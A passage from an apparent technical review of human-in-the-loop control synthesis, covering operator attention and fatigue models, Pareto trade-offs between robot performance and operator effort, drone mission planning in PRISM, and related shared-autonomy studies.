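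They then compute three policies. In the fastest, the machine starts on the small object and requests the operator's attention at the same time. Once attentive, the operator takes the large object, where human skill helps most, and then the small one if the machine has missed it. In the policy with the least operator effort, the machine does everything and never requests attention.

The third policy gives speed a weight of 0.8 and effort a weight of 0.2. It matches the fastest policy until only the small object is left. The controller then signals the operator to relax. If the operator is already attentive, they make one attempt as their attention drops, and the machine takes over if that attempt fails.

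The figures below, which follow from the published policies, show how much difference this makes. For simplicity, they are based on an operator who always does as asked, and they include effort only until both objects are in the box.

| Policy | Expected attempts | Attention cost | Discounted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest | 2.491 | 24.9 | 0.970 |
| Weights 0.8 and 0.2 | 2.492 | 24.1 | 0.970 |
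| Least effort | 3.176 | 15.9 | 0.957 |

The compromise policy differs from the fastest one only when the machine misses the small object on its first attempt, which happens 15 percent of the time. It requires about 3 percent less attention from the operator, so a weight of 0.2 does not reduce the operator's work by a fifth.

Some of the costs are odd. An operator who pays no attention still costs 5 per step, half as much as one who is fully attentive. Because the cost depends on the attention level at the end of the step, the operator's last attempt at the small object costs no more than an attempt by the machine. Steering the arm costs nothing beyond the attention it takes, though Fu and Topcu say it would be straightforward to add a cost for the operator's actions.

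### What the Tchebycheff method adds

The effort column in the table spans about 9 points and the success column about 0.013, so raw weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would leave success with almost no influence. Fu and Topcu therefore divide each weight by the range of its objective. Tchebycheff scalarisation, described earlier, then picks the policy with the smallest worst shortfall from the ideal:

minimise max(λ₁ · shortfall₁, λ₂ · shortfall₂) + ε · (λ₁ · shortfall₁ + λ₂ · shortfall₂)

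Here λ₁ and λ₂ are the rescaled weights. The small ε term rules out policies that tie on the larger shortfall but do worse than necessary on the other. The unknowns are the discounted frequencies with which the system visits each state and takes each action there. Both objectives are linear in these frequencies, so linear programming solves the problem. If the solution uses two actions in the same state, the controller picks between them at random, in proportion to their frequencies.

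Fu and Topcu write that weighted sums find only the solutions on the convex part of the Pareto front, which is the whole front once a controller may randomise. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, prove that in a discounted MDP whose starting distribution covers every state, the achievable outcomes form a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. Every point on the front is then optimal for some weighted sum. The difficulty is that for most weights the optimum is a corner, and for the few others all points along an edge are tied.

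An example in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows this. One action scores 0.2 on the first objective and 0.8 on the second, and another scores 0.8 and 0.2. Choosing between them at random can give any point on the line between, depending on the probabilities. A weighted sum always selects the second action when the first objective has a weight of 0.51, and always selects the first action when that weight is 0.49. At exactly 0.5, all the mixtures score the same, so the weights don't determine which to choose. With the Tchebycheff method, a small change in the weights produces a small change in the outcome. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 lead to the even mixture, which scores 0.5 on both objectives, and weights of 0.6 and 0.4 lead to scores of 0.56 and 0.44.

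The method's advantage is therefore control over the compromise, since it reaches no outcomes that weighted sums cannot. Its drawback for the operator is some unpredictability, though this can be small when the objectives are long-run averages. For that case, Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, show that neighbouring corners of the front differ in the action taken in just one state, so a controller can reach any point on the edge between them by randomising in that state alone. An operator working with such a robot would find it consistent except in one situation, in which it would sometimes ask for help and sometimes not.

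In Fu and Topcu's second example, a robot crosses a five-by-five grid of pavement, grass, gravel and sand. It must either visit one region and then another, or keep returning to a third indefinitely, while avoiding obstacles. The operator's attention can be low, moderate or high, with a penalty of 1, 5 or 10 per step, and the operator can take over only when attention is high.

| Terrain | Machine moves correctly | Operator moves correctly |
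|---|---|---|
| Pavement | 95% | 95% |
| Grass | 80% | 90% |
| Gravel | 75% | 85% |
| Sand | 65% | 80% |

On sand, the machine needs 1.54 attempts on average to make one correct move, for an attention cost of 1.5 if the operator's attention is low. The operator needs only 1.25 attempts, but the attention cost is 12.5. On pavement, the operator is no better than the machine. Human control is therefore worth the extra attention mainly on rough ground, especially next to an obstacle, where a wrong move can end the mission. Fu and Topcu computed a policy for each of nine weightings, with the weight on the specification ranging from 0.1 to 0.9. All nine policies were randomised, whereas the compromise policy for the robot arm happened to be deterministic.

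The weights trade the whole specification, including obstacle avoidance, against operator effort. A designer could instead set a minimum for the first objective and minimise effort subject to it. That would add only one linear constraint to the program, but it would bound the discounted score rather than the chance of a collision.

### An operator whose skill never changes

Fu and Topcu did not measure any of the numbers in these examples. They assume the three models are available from prior knowledge or experiments, and say that in practice a system might have to learn them.

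They also point out that attention in their model determines whether the operator can take over but not how well the operator then performs. A bored or tired person would do worse at some tasks, they write, so the human's success rates should depend on the operator's state. In the robot arm example, suppose tiredness cuts the operator's success rate with the large object from 75 to 40 percent. If the controller keeps to the "fastest" policy, the job takes 3.66 attempts on average and uses 36.6 units of attention, compared with 3.18 attempts and 15.9 units for the machine alone. Once the operator's rate falls below about 50 percent, asking for help makes the job slower as well as more tiring, and the controller cannot detect this.

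Fu and Topcu's remedy is to use a separate human model for each state of the operator and then run the same optimisation. A year later, Feng and colleagues modelled accuracy as falling with fatigue. Two other simplifications are harder to remove. The attention model has no memory, so it treats an operator who has been on high alert for an hour as being as ready as one who has just sat down. The controller is also given the operator's exact attention level, whereas a real system would have to infer it, a problem that researchers took up from 2020.

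Topcu and other colleagues later replaced switching with blending, in which the robot follows a combination of the human's command and the machine's. *Synthesis of Shared Control Protocols with Provable Safety and Performance Guarantees* (Jansen, Cubuktepe and Topcu, 2016) treats fatigue and the difficulty of the problem as causes of randomness in the human's commands. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues, 2019) estimates the human's behaviour with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from what they do. Treating fatigue as randomness makes the modelled commands less reliable, but it doesn't by itself make them worse as a shift goes on.

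### When help lowers workload and raises success

In both of Fu and Topcu's examples, the human is at least as good as the machine at everything. More human control therefore means better performance, and the only question is how much of it is worth the operator's effort. This is an assumption in the examples' numbers, and the mathematics would work just as well if the machine were better at some things.

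A user study from 2026 suggests that the second case is common with current robots. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, combined joystick commands with those of a pretrained vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They compared three ways of combining them:

- Takeover: the robot follows the person whenever the joystick moves, and the model otherwise.
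- Equal blending: while the joystick moves, the robot follows the average of the two commands.
- Agreement weighting: the model's share is 1/(1 + e^(−6c)), where c is 1 if the two commands point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. The model's share is then 99.8, 50 or 0.2 percent.

Fourteen people did two tasks in simulation, and thirteen of them did two more with a real robot arm. They didn't know which method was active. After using each method, they rated their workload from 0 to 100 on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire.

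| Method | Success, simulation | Workload, simulation | Success, real arm | Workload, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 8.3% | – | 8.3% | – |
| Joystick alone | 44.0% | 49.0 | 34.5% | 53.8 |
| Takeover | 65.5% | 32.2 | 77.4% | 36.2 |
| Equal blending | 44.0% | 53.1 | 64.3% | 38.5 |
| Agreement weighting | 75.0% | 31.1 | 67.2% | 41.2 |

With the real arm, all three forms of assistance raised success and lowered reported workload, and no one preferred the joystick alone. In simulation, agreement weighting significantly improved success, takeover improved it but not significantly, and equal blending had no benefit. Zhou and colleagues suggest that one of the simulated tasks required a long movement directly opposite to the one the model was making, and equal blending cancels out opposite commands of the same strength.

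In Fu and Topcu's terms, full manual control would not be on the Pareto front here, because takeover is better on both objectives. A trade-off remains between the model alone, which requires no operator effort but nearly always fails, and takeover, in which a person intervenes slightly less than half of the time. The study is therefore consistent with the idea of a front, but it shows that more automation need not mean less safety, and that a designer who starts from manual control may be able to improve both objectives before having to choose between them.

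The size of the improvement depends on the conditions. Trials were limited to 30 seconds in simulation and 50 seconds with the real arm, where successful manual attempts took 42 seconds on average, so some of the manual failures were probably people running out of time. On a separate benchmark, giving an expert three times as long raised manual success from 47 to 87 percent per subtask. On one set of simulated tasks, experts did slightly better alone, with 98.8 percent success against 92.6 to 97.4 percent with assistance. But assistance cut the time their hands were on the controls to between 11 and 30 percent, the kind of trade between performance and effort that Fu and Topcu had in mind.

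These results do not measure fatigue. The trials lasted less than a minute each, and the intervention rate counts only joystick movement. Someone who steers 45 percent of the time may still have to watch the robot the whole time, and Fu and Topcu's attention cost is meant to capture that watching. The method also comes without a proof. Zhou and colleagues warn that if the model steers left around an obstacle and the person steers right, blending their commands can drive the robot into it.

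*Assistron* (2026) also reports lower workload when people share control with a pretrained model, which ran by itself for over half of the task. In *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026), Liang, Tian and colleagues tested 30 people on tasks with two robot arms. The system helped when sensors suggested that the operator had been frustrated, stressed, tired or sad for a full second. People spent more time in focused or happy states than under manual control, but their task performance was comparable.

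The clearest exception in the SAPS study was a man with quadriplegia who had long experience of controlling robots and used a joystick adapted to his shoulder movements. With the real arm, assistance made him 15.5 percent faster at the same success rate, but he rated his workload at 27.5 without it and between 36.7 and 44.2 with it. He ranked manual control first in simulation and with the real arm. Zhou and colleagues think his expertise may explain this, and he had no training with the assistance. He is only one person, but a controller that minimised the time he spent using the joystick would have given him assistance, even though he found it more work.

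## A drone operator whose accuracy falls with workload and fatigue, 2015

In Fu and Topcu's model, the operator steers a robot arm as well at the end of a job as at the beginning. In 2015, Feng, Topcu and two colleagues modelled an operator whose performance declines, and asked how the best route for a camera drone depends on its operator's accuracy, workload and fatigue.

They found no existing operator model that suited controller synthesis. In their view, queue models such as Savla and Frazzoli's are too abstract to describe someone who picks roads and judges pictures. Models of choices between two options cover too few tasks, and cognitive architectures, which simulate a person's thinking in detail, do not reduce to compact mathematics. So they modeled a hypothetical operator, using invented numbers.

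### The map and the drone

The drone watches six waypoints (w1 to w6), and nine road points (r1 to r9) mark the roads between them. Each waypoint has eight points around it, 45 degrees apart, through which the drone arrives and leaves, so there are 6 + 48 + 9 = 63 positions. Some positions lie in restricted operating zones, where flying is dangerous or an adversary is more likely to detect the drone. In the code published as PRISM's *Human-in-the-Loop UAV Mission Planning*, the zones contain road point r8, two of the eight points around w3 and one of those around w5.

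The operator picks the next road at waypoints w2, w5 and w6, which Feng and colleagues call checkpoints. The controller picks it at the other three waypoints, and at most road points it also chooses whether the drone flies on or turns back. The angle at which the drone enters or leaves a waypoint is random.

### The operator

At each waypoint, the operator takes a picture. Before each attempt, the model sets the operator's workload to low or high with equal probability. The picture is good with probability p_l if the workload is low and p_h if it is high. After a bad picture, the drone circles the waypoint and the operator tries again. After a good one, the drone moves on.

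A counter, k, records how many pictures the operator has taken since the mission began. It affects accuracy as follows:

p_l(k) = p_l(0) if k < T, and f · p_l(0) if k ≥ T

T is the fatigue threshold and f is the fatigue discount, a number between 0 and 1. The formula for p_h has the same form. In most of the experiments, p_l(0) = 0.9, p_h(0) = 0.8, T = 10 and f = 0.7. Under low workload, a fresh operator therefore succeeds on 90 percent of attempts and a tired one on 63 percent. The counter stops at the threshold, which keeps the model finite.

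Feng and colleagues cite a vigilance experiment in which response rates began to fall after as little as three minutes and levelled off at 70 to 80 percent of their initial level. The discount, a single drop to 70 percent, roughly matches that plateau. The experiment doesn't support the threshold, because it measured minutes on watch and the model counts pictures. In the model, an operator who has watched a screen for an hour but taken only two pictures is still fresh.

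### Combining the two models

Feng and colleagues model the operator and the drone separately, then combine the two models. When both models contain an action, such as "circle again", they make the transition together and their probabilities multiply. When only one contains the action, the other's state doesn't change. The operator model is purely probabilistic, so the drone makes every choice in the combined model, and a policy for that model is a flight plan.

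The combined model has about 60,000 states, each of which includes the drone's position, the picture count, the current workload, the result of the last picture, the operator's last choice of road and a list of the waypoints already visited. Feng and colleagues used PRISM, a program that computes optimal policies for probabilistic models. By their account it can handle MDPs with up to 10¹⁰ states, so a much more detailed model of the operator would have fit.

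With two objectives, the computation becomes a linear program, as it did for Fu and Topcu. The specification can include an upper bound on the expected time and another on the expected number of zone visits, and a single policy has to meet both.

### What a tired operator costs

In the example, each flight between neighbouring points takes 60 time units and each extra circle takes 10. In the published code, a picture that succeeds on the first attempt takes no time.

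Since the workload is low half the time, a fresh operator succeeds on 85 percent of attempts and needs 1/0.85 = 1.18 attempts per waypoint. A tired operator succeeds on 0.7 × 85 = 59.5 percent and needs 1.68 attempts. Fatigue therefore adds half an attempt per waypoint, or about 5 time units, a twelfth of the time needed to fly one road segment.

Feng and colleagues also tried less accurate operators. The table applies the same arithmetic to each pair of accuracies.

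| Accuracy, low / high workload | Attempts when fresh | Attempts when tired | Time added by fatigue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 / 0.8 | 1.18 | 1.68 | 5 |
| 0.5 / 0.4 | 2.22 | 3.17 | 10 |
| 0.3 / 0.1 | 5.00 | 7.14 | 21 |
| 0.2 / 0.1 | 6.67 | 9.52 | 29 |

Poor accuracy adds far more time than fatigue does. Replacing the first operator with the last adds 55 time units per waypoint, even when both are fresh. Poor accuracy also brings fatigue on sooner, because the last operator has usually taken ten pictures by the second waypoint.

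An accurate operator may never get tired. Three good pictures take 3.5 attempts on average, and the chance of needing more than ten is about 1 in 100,000. Six good pictures, one for each waypoint on the map, need more than ten attempts only 1 percent of the time. With T = 10, fatigue matters only if the drone keeps returning to waypoints it has already covered, which happens because the operator often sends it down the wrong road. Feng and colleagues found that the expected time to cover all six waypoints falls as T rises or as f approaches 1.

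The code also starts the discount one picture later than the formula, when k exceeds the threshold instead of when k reaches it. The difference is negligible at these numbers.

### Time against restricted zones

In their main result, Feng and colleagues plot a mission's expected completion time against its expected number of visits to restricted zones. The mission starts at w1 and has to cover w2 and w6. At the fast end of the Pareto front, it takes about 400 time units, with 0.75 zone visits on average. Avoiding the zones entirely takes at least 1,040 time units. Averaged over the whole front, each visit avoided adds about 850 time units, or 14 road segments.

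These numbers follow from the map. From w1, the drone reaches w2 in two segments. From there, the short route to w6 takes three segments but passes through r8, which is in a zone, while the safe route goes back through w1 and takes five. Because w2 is a checkpoint, the operator decides which road the drone takes out of it.

PRISM's published code leaves how often the operator picks each road as parameters. Suppose at w2 the operator picks the short road half the time and each of the other three roads one time in six. The fastest policy uses the short road whenever the operator picks it, and goes the safe way round if the operator picks the road towards w1. If the operator picks either of the remaining two, the drone flies one segment and turns back to w2, where the operator takes another picture and picks again. The policy that never enters a zone does the same, except that it also turns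 back from the short road.

| | Fastest policy | Zone-free policy |
|---|---|---|
| Road segments flown | 6.5 | 17 |
| Visits to w2 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Pictures the operator takes | 3.2 | 10.2 |
| Completion time | 395 | 1,042 |
| Chance of entering a zone | 75% | 0% |
| Chance of an eleventh picture | 0.1% | 31% |

All figures except the percentages are averages. The times and zone visits match both ends of the published front, so this habit probably explains the front.

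The zone-free policy is optimal within the model, but it depends entirely on the assumption that the operator's choice at w2 is a fresh random draw every time. The controller can therefore keep bringing the drone back to w2 until the operator picks the road the policy needs, which takes six picks on average. A real operator who chose the short road for a reason would presumably choose it again or override the drone.

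It also triples the operator's work, which neither objective includes. Fu and Topcu penalized operator effort separately. Here, workload and fatigue affect the mission's outcome, but the controller is penalized for the operator's work only through the time that retries take. Safety can also be traded against time, but covering the waypoints is required.

### What moves the front

Feng and colleagues plot the front again for different operators. Lower accuracy shifts it towards longer missions. Changing T and f shifts it less, and they suggest that fatigue may matter less than accuracy. The largest and most irregular shifts come from changing which roads the operator tends to choose. The more likely the operator is to choose a road through a zone, the further the front moves towards longer missions and more visits.

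The delays explain the size of these effects. A tired operator adds 5 time units at a waypoint, while each wrong turn at a checkpoint adds two segments, or 120 time units. Under the zone-free policy above, an operator who never tired would save about 8 of the 1,042 time units. If the operator picked the short road 25 percent of the time instead of 50, the average would fall to about 790 time units. At 80 percent, it would rise to about 2,180.

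The finding that fatigue matters little therefore depends on the invented times and is not evidence about drone operators in general. If each extra circle took as long as a road segment, fatigue would add 30 time units per waypoint. If a tired operator also chose roads less carefully, fatigue would change the variable that matters most in the model. Feng and colleagues suggest linking fatigue to road choice, but in this version the operator's road habits stay the same from the first picture to the last.

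### Plans for two operators

One aim of the work was to compute a separate plan for each operator, because people differ a good deal at this kind of task. Feng and colleagues cite, among other evidence, a review of 53 studies in which introverts did better than extraverts at visual detection. They imagine a library of operator models, built from training logs and interviews, that software could use to compute a plan on demand.

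Their example again covers w1, w2 and w6, but now minimises fuel. Each road segment costs one unit and circling is free. One operator always avoids the zones, choosing r5 at w2 and r2 at w6. The best plan for this operator visits w6 first and returns through w1:

w1 → r1 → r2 → w6 → r2 → r1 → w1 → r9 → w2

It uses 8 units of fuel. The other operator chooses r7 at w2 and r3 at w6, perhaps from lack of training or because a high workload hides the danger. The best plan is now

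w1 → r9 → w2 → r7 → r8 → w6

which uses 5 units and passes through a zone at r8.

The two plans differ only because the two people choose different roads. Accuracy, workload and fatigue don't affect either plan, since circling uses no fuel, so an exhausted operator would get the same route as a fresh one. Because the objective leaves out safety, the controller uses the second operator's bad habit as a shortcut, which saves three units of fuel.

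### What the model leaves out

Data from real operators could replace the invented numbers, but some restrictions in the model's structure would remain.

The controller cannot manage the operator's workload, because the 50/50 draw represents the operator's other tasks, such as supervising other drones, and the drone's actions do not affect it. The controller also cannot wait until the operator is less busy, a decision the queue models were designed to work out. Workload is drawn independently for each picture, so a high workload does not carry over to the next. If workload instead stayed the same throughout a visit, the accurate operator would need barely more attempts on average, 1.181 instead of 1.176. The operator with accuracies of 0.3 and 0.1 would need 6.7 instead of 5, because a visit that began under high workload would take ten attempts on average.

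In the 2015 model, the operator never recovers from fatigue, so the controller can protect the operator only by asking for fewer pictures. Models from 2017 onwards add recovery. Idleness also has no effect in the 2015 model. If each picture took 10 time units, the operator in the zone-free plan would be busy for a tenth of the mission. Under the inverted-U law used in the queue models, boredom would lower this operator's performance.

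In the model, fatigue lengthens a mission but never lowers the quality of the pictures the operator accepts. An operator whose accuracy has dropped to 60 percent still recognises every bad picture and asks for another. In practice, tired operators would presumably also accept pictures they should reject, so a mission could finish on schedule having missed its target.

Fatigue also adds no danger in the 2015 model, where the operator's condition affects only speed. The code records a zone visit each time the drone flies on from a point inside a zone, so ten extra circles at w3, which has a zone at its edge, count the same as none. If circling near a zone made detection more likely, fatigue would move the front up as well as to the right.

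### Later versions

The journal version, *Synthesis of Human-in-the-Loop Control Protocols for Autonomous Systems* (Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues, 2016), uses the same approach, with both an MDP and a stochastic game, and demonstrates it on a detailed drone mission-planning case study.

Feng and new co-authors then used the drone to test other methods, and the operator mattered less. In *Multi-Objective Controller Synthesis with Uncertain Human Preferences* (2021), Feng, Kayla Boggess, Chen and Parker asked how to trade time against risk when a person can give only a range for the weights, such as 0.1 to 0.2 for one objective and 0.8 to 0.9 for the other. Their method returns a set of allowed actions for each state, so that the drone has alternatives if one becomes impossible.

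PRISM code for that study keeps the accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8 and the discount of 0.7, and puts them on a smaller map. Three routes there are worth considering:

| Route | Flight time | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 6 | 5 |
| Through five waypoints | 8 | 2 |
| Through four waypoints | 12 | 0 |

A retry takes 1 time unit, so the operator adds less than one unit to any of these routes. Fatigue now sets in only after 500, 1,000 or 2,000 pictures, depending on the version, but the mission needs at most five good ones. The operator therefore never gets tired, and the fatigue counter only makes the model bigger. Each extra 100 pictures before fatigue adds 5,700 states, so the model grows from 28,401 states at 500 pictures to 113,901 at 2,000. This is a fair way to test whether an algorithm scales, but it gives no evidence about operators. The 100 people in the accompanying user study compared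 routes for a robot on a grid and did not operate drones.

### An average of 0.75 visits

Both objectives on the 2015 front are expected values, or averages over many missions. An average of 0.75 zone visits could mean one visit in 75 percent of missions or three visits in 25 percent. If each visit carries a 10 percent chance of detection, the drone is detected on 7.5 percent of missions in the first case and 6.8 percent in the second. But if a single visit means losing the drone, it is lost on 75 percent and 25 percent of missions respectively.

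In the fastest policy above, the drone enters the zone at most once, so the average number of visits equals the probability of a visit. That isn't true for every mission or map, and a designer can't tell from the front alone whether it is. A limit on the average also doesn't protect any particular mission. A controller can satisfy "at most 0.1 visits on average" by following the fastest policy on 13 percent of missions, three quarters of which go through the zone, and the zone-free policy on the rest.

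Mission times also vary widely around the average. The zone-free policy takes 1,042 time units on average, but half of all missions finish in about 800 or less. About 9 percent take nearly 2,000 or more, because the operator keeps choosing other roads.

*Distributional Probabilistic Model Checking* (Elsayed-Aly, Parker and Feng, 2023) addresses this by computing the whole distribution of a cost instead of its average. The method can then minimise the conditional value-at-risk, which is the average cost over the worst cases, such as the worst tenth of missions at a level of 0.9. Computing it is harder because the best action may depend on the cost so far, so the controller has to track a budget as part of the state.

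Elsayed-Aly and colleagues tested a version of the drone mission with w2, w5 and w6 to cover, minimising mission time without considering zone visits. The ordinary policy took 124.1 time units on average and 169.6 in the worst cases. The cautious policy took 134.9 on average and 169.1 in the worst cases, so it made the average mission 9 percent longer and the worst cases only half a time unit shorter. The budget also increased the model from 17,000 states to 1.7 million and the computing time from under a second to 39 minutes. Much of the delay in the worst cases probably comes from the operator's random choices, which no flight plan can remove. Caution might help more with zone visits, because the drone can turn back.

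A designer can also state the requirement as a probability. *Robust Probabilistic Model Checking with Continuous Reward Domains* (2025) gives a procedure, with bounded error, for checking requirements of the form

Pr(X ≤ r*) ≥ α

where X is the total cost of a mission, r* a limit and α the required probability. With X as the number of zone visits, r* = 0 and α = 0.99, this says that at least 99 percent of missions must avoid the zones altogether. The fastest policy fails that test badly, and so does the policy that mixes the two to average 0.1 visits.

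The strictest option is to forbid every move that leads into a zone and let the controller optimise over the remaining moves. In the 2015 model, the resulting zone-free policy keeps the drone out of the zones on every mission, whatever the operator chooses, but it cannot guarantee a finishing time. If the drone carries fuel for 20 road segments, it runs out before reaching w6 on 28 percent of missions.

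## Operators whose choices cannot be predicted: synthesis as a game, from 2015

The flight plans computed so far for the 2015 drone mission rely on known probabilities for the road the operator picks at each checkpoint. Feng and colleagues doubt that these probabilities are always available. A new operator has no training logs, and an operator with good logs may still depart from past habits. Operators may also need to redirect the drone because of something unforeseen, and past habits are least useful for predicting their choices then. In the second half of their paper, Feng and colleagues therefore drop the probabilities for the operator's choice of road. They also let the operator choose the angle at which the drone passes a waypoint, since the operator may know which angle gives the best picture.

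### The operator as a second player

The model is now a stochastic game, in which each state belongs to the drone, the operator or chance. The software gives every state a value, the expected time left in the mission. In a drone state, this is the lowest value the drone can reach with any of its moves. In an operator state, it is the highest value the operator can force, and in a chance state it is the average. The value at the start of the mission is

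min over drone plans, max over operator choices, of E[mission time]

The drone has a plan that takes no longer than this on average, whatever the operator chooses. Feng and colleagues call such a plan a winning strategy.

Only the choices are free. Picture quality and workload are still chance events with the same invented probabilities as before.

### Delegation

A worst-case operator with full control at the checkpoints could send the drone round the loop w2, w6, w5 forever, so that it never covered all six waypoints. Feng and colleagues consider this unrealistic and rule it out with a delegation probability, d. At each checkpoint, the operator lets the drone choose the road with probability d and otherwise may choose any road. They argue that d is easier to measure than a full set of road probabilities because it doesn't depend on the map. An engineer could estimate it by counting how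 often operators delegated in training.

The effect of d is easy to work out for the mission that starts at w1 and covers w2 and w6. The drone flies to w2 first, which takes two road segments. If the operator then delegates, it reaches w6 in three more. If not, the worst operator sends it down an unhelpful road, and it flies one segment and turns back. If V is the expected number of segments from w2, then

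V = 3d + (1 − d)(2 + V), so V = 1 + 2/d

At 60 time units per segment, the whole mission takes 60 × (3 + 2/d) units. Avoiding the zones adds two segments, because the drone has to go back through w1. These figures do not include the time for repeated pictures.

| Delegation probability | Guaranteed time, fastest plan | Guaranteed time, no zones entered |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 300 | 420 |
| 0.5 | 420 | 540 |
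| 0.4 | 480 | 600 |
| 0.2 | 780 | 900 |
| 0.1 | 1,380 | 1,500 |
| 0 | no limit | no limit |

The second column agrees with Feng and colleagues' plot of mission time for delegation probabilities from 0.4 to 1, whose time axis runs from 300 to 500. They also plot fronts of time against zone visits for probabilities from 0 to 0.5. As in the table, faster missions involve more visits, and missions take longer when there is less delegation.

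Some of the published figures for low delegation probabilities are doubtful. With nothing delegated, Feng and colleagues report an expected time of about 3,500 units, nearly nine times that of the fastest plan for an operator with known habits. But under the rules of the game, this time should be infinite. An operator who always picks r5 at w2 and r4 at w5 can keep the drone on that stretch of road forever, and can do something similar if the drone visits w6 first. Feng and colleagues don't explain the 3,500. They also plot fronts for a delegation probability of 0.1 on a time axis that ends at 1,100, below the 1,380 in their table.

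Feng and colleagues describe delegation as a weaker assumption than a distribution over roads, but it can be more optimistic. The earlier operator with known habits never delegates, and picks the road the zone-free plan needs one time in six. An operator who delegates one time in six and otherwise obstructs whenever possible causes the same average delay, 17 segments. A designer who assumes d = 0.5 therefore promises a zone-free mission in about half the time it would take with the first operator. If real operators delegate less often than they did in training, that promise no longer holds.

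### An operator who starts out tired

One plot for the game shows mission time for five values of the fatigue discount, from 0.2 to 1. Feng and colleagues set the fatigue threshold to T = 0, so the discount applies from the first picture, and the plot compares operators with different fixed accuracies. It doesn't show what happens as an operator tires, when fatigue sets in, or how a controller should respond to it.

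A coding error also seems to have affected this plot. In the version PRISM published, a tired operator under high workload gets a good picture every time, because the code marks both possible outcomes as good. With a discount of 0.2, the usual accuracies and a delegation probability of 0.4, the paper's formula gives a mission time of about 650 units, while the code gives just under 500. The plot's axis stops at 500, so the published curves probably understate the effect of low accuracy.

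Feng and colleagues suggest making delegation depend on the operator's condition, since people may hand over more decisions when they are tired or busy. Fatigue could then speed up this mission, because the drone would choose its own road more often.

### An operator who eventually gives way

*Playing Against Fair Adversaries in Stochastic Games with Total Rewards* (Castro, D'Argenio and colleagues, 2021) rules out endless obstruction without relying on a probability. It requires the operator to be fair, meaning that if the game returns to one of the operator's decisions infinitely often, the operator must make every choice available there infinitely often.

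In Castro and colleagues' version of the drone mission, each good picture at a new waypoint earns a reward, and every flight carries some risk of ending the mission. An unfair operator could make the drone circle one waypoint forever in search of a better picture. They prove that a game always ends against a fair operator exactly when it always ends against one who chooses uniformly at random, and software can check the second condition quickly. Delegation is a separate parameter in their model, so it affects how much reward the drone collects but isn't needed to make the mission end.

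The fairness assumption puts no limit on delay, since an operator who obstructs the drone a million times and then gives way is still fair. It therefore suits a drone that is collecting rewards but can't guarantee that a drone will meet a deadline. Castro and colleagues warn that their results may not hold if the players swap roles.

### Admissible operating regions

Feng and colleagues propose the admissible operating region, an option between assuming one exact distribution over the operator's choices and assuming nothing about them. The region is a set of distributions, and the plan must work for all of them. With three choices, X, Y and Z, every possible distribution is a point in a triangle whose corners are "always X", "always Y" and "always Z". An MDP uses a single point, the unrestricted game uses the whole triangle, and an operating region is a smaller triangle inside the large one.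 The smaller triangle's corners might come from the habits of several operators or from one operator on different days.

As an invented example, suppose that after a checkpoint the mission takes another 3 minutes if the operator picks X, 5 minutes for Y and 12 minutes for Z. The drone could also bypass the checkpoint, which takes 6 minutes. Training data show three patterns:

| Pattern | X | Y | Z | Expected minutes |
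|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 20% | 10% | 4.3 |
| B | 30% | 60% | 10% | 5.1 |
| C | 40% | 20% | 40% | 7.0 |

With no assumption about the operator, the worst case is 12 minutes, so the drone takes the bypass. With the region ABC, the worst case is 7 minutes, at pattern C, because any mixture of the three patterns gives an average of their times. The drone still takes the bypass. Feng and colleagues analyse the game to find the worst corner, study operators more closely there, and repeat until the guaranteed performance is good enough. If closer study replaced C with a pattern of 50, 25 and 25 percent, the worst case would be 5.75 minutes and the drone would use the checkpoint.

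The guarantee has improved from 6 minutes to 5.75, but it now depends on the operator staying inside the smaller region. If a tired operator picks Z half the time, X 30 percent and Y 20 percent, the checkpoint takes 7.9 minutes on average, and the bypass would have been better. A designer could protect against this by adding a tired operator's habits as another corner of the region. The plan would then allow for fatigue without any need to detect it, but would be more cautious than necessary when the operator was fresh.

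Feng and colleagues present operating regions as an extension and don't test them. The same idea exists under other names. The survey *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021) describes uncertain MDPs, where a specification must hold for every probability in an allowed set.

### A game with measured accuracy

Feng and colleagues did not measure a delegation probability or an operating region. Elfar, Zhu and colleagues collected human data for a drone game in *Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols* (2019), but there the operator is on the controller's side, against an attacker who feeds the drone false GPS positions. The operator checks the drone's location by comparing the camera picture with a map.

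In their experiment, 36 people made 641 such checks. Most compared road patterns and were wrong 15 percent of the time, while those who relied on terrain or landmarks were wrong about 20 percent. A model trained on a separate survey, in which people judged how alike pairs of locations looked, predicts the chance of a correct answer at each place. The synthesised protocol recommends a route and times for checks, and limits the operator's workload. Elfar and colleagues assume that the operator's accuracy depends on the place, and that skill, current workload and repetition make no difference.

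### A robot that delivers work

Later researchers applied game-based synthesis to people in other settings. Schlossman, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Achieving Formal Guarantees for Human-Aware Controllers in Human-Robot Interactions*, built a robot that brings a worker new tasks and takes away finished ones. The robot saves the worker from walking, but the worker is overloaded if it comes too often and idle if it comes too rarely.

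They use reactive synthesis, which assigns no probabilities and requires the controller to succeed against everything the environment is allowed to do. The worker's backlog is measured from 0 to 100 percent of what the workstation can hold. The specification is

□(backlog > 0) ∧ □(backlog ≤ 87%) ∧ □◇(robot returns finished work)

In the model, the worker normally clears 3.3 percent every 10 seconds, and each delivery adds 50 percent, or two and a half minutes' work. The robot must therefore arrive when the backlog is at most 36.7 percent. Because the robot's movements vary in duration, the backlog may fall by zero to twice the usual amount on each step of a journey, and by up to five times that amount while the robot is unloading.

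Schlossman and colleagues found that the specification is achievable only if the initial backlog is at least 30 percent. The robot needs two steps to get within reach of the workstation, and people in its way can delay it by two more. In those four steps, the worker can clear as much as 26.7 percent, which leaves 3.3 percent when the robot makes its delivery. If the backlog started any lower, the worker could run out.

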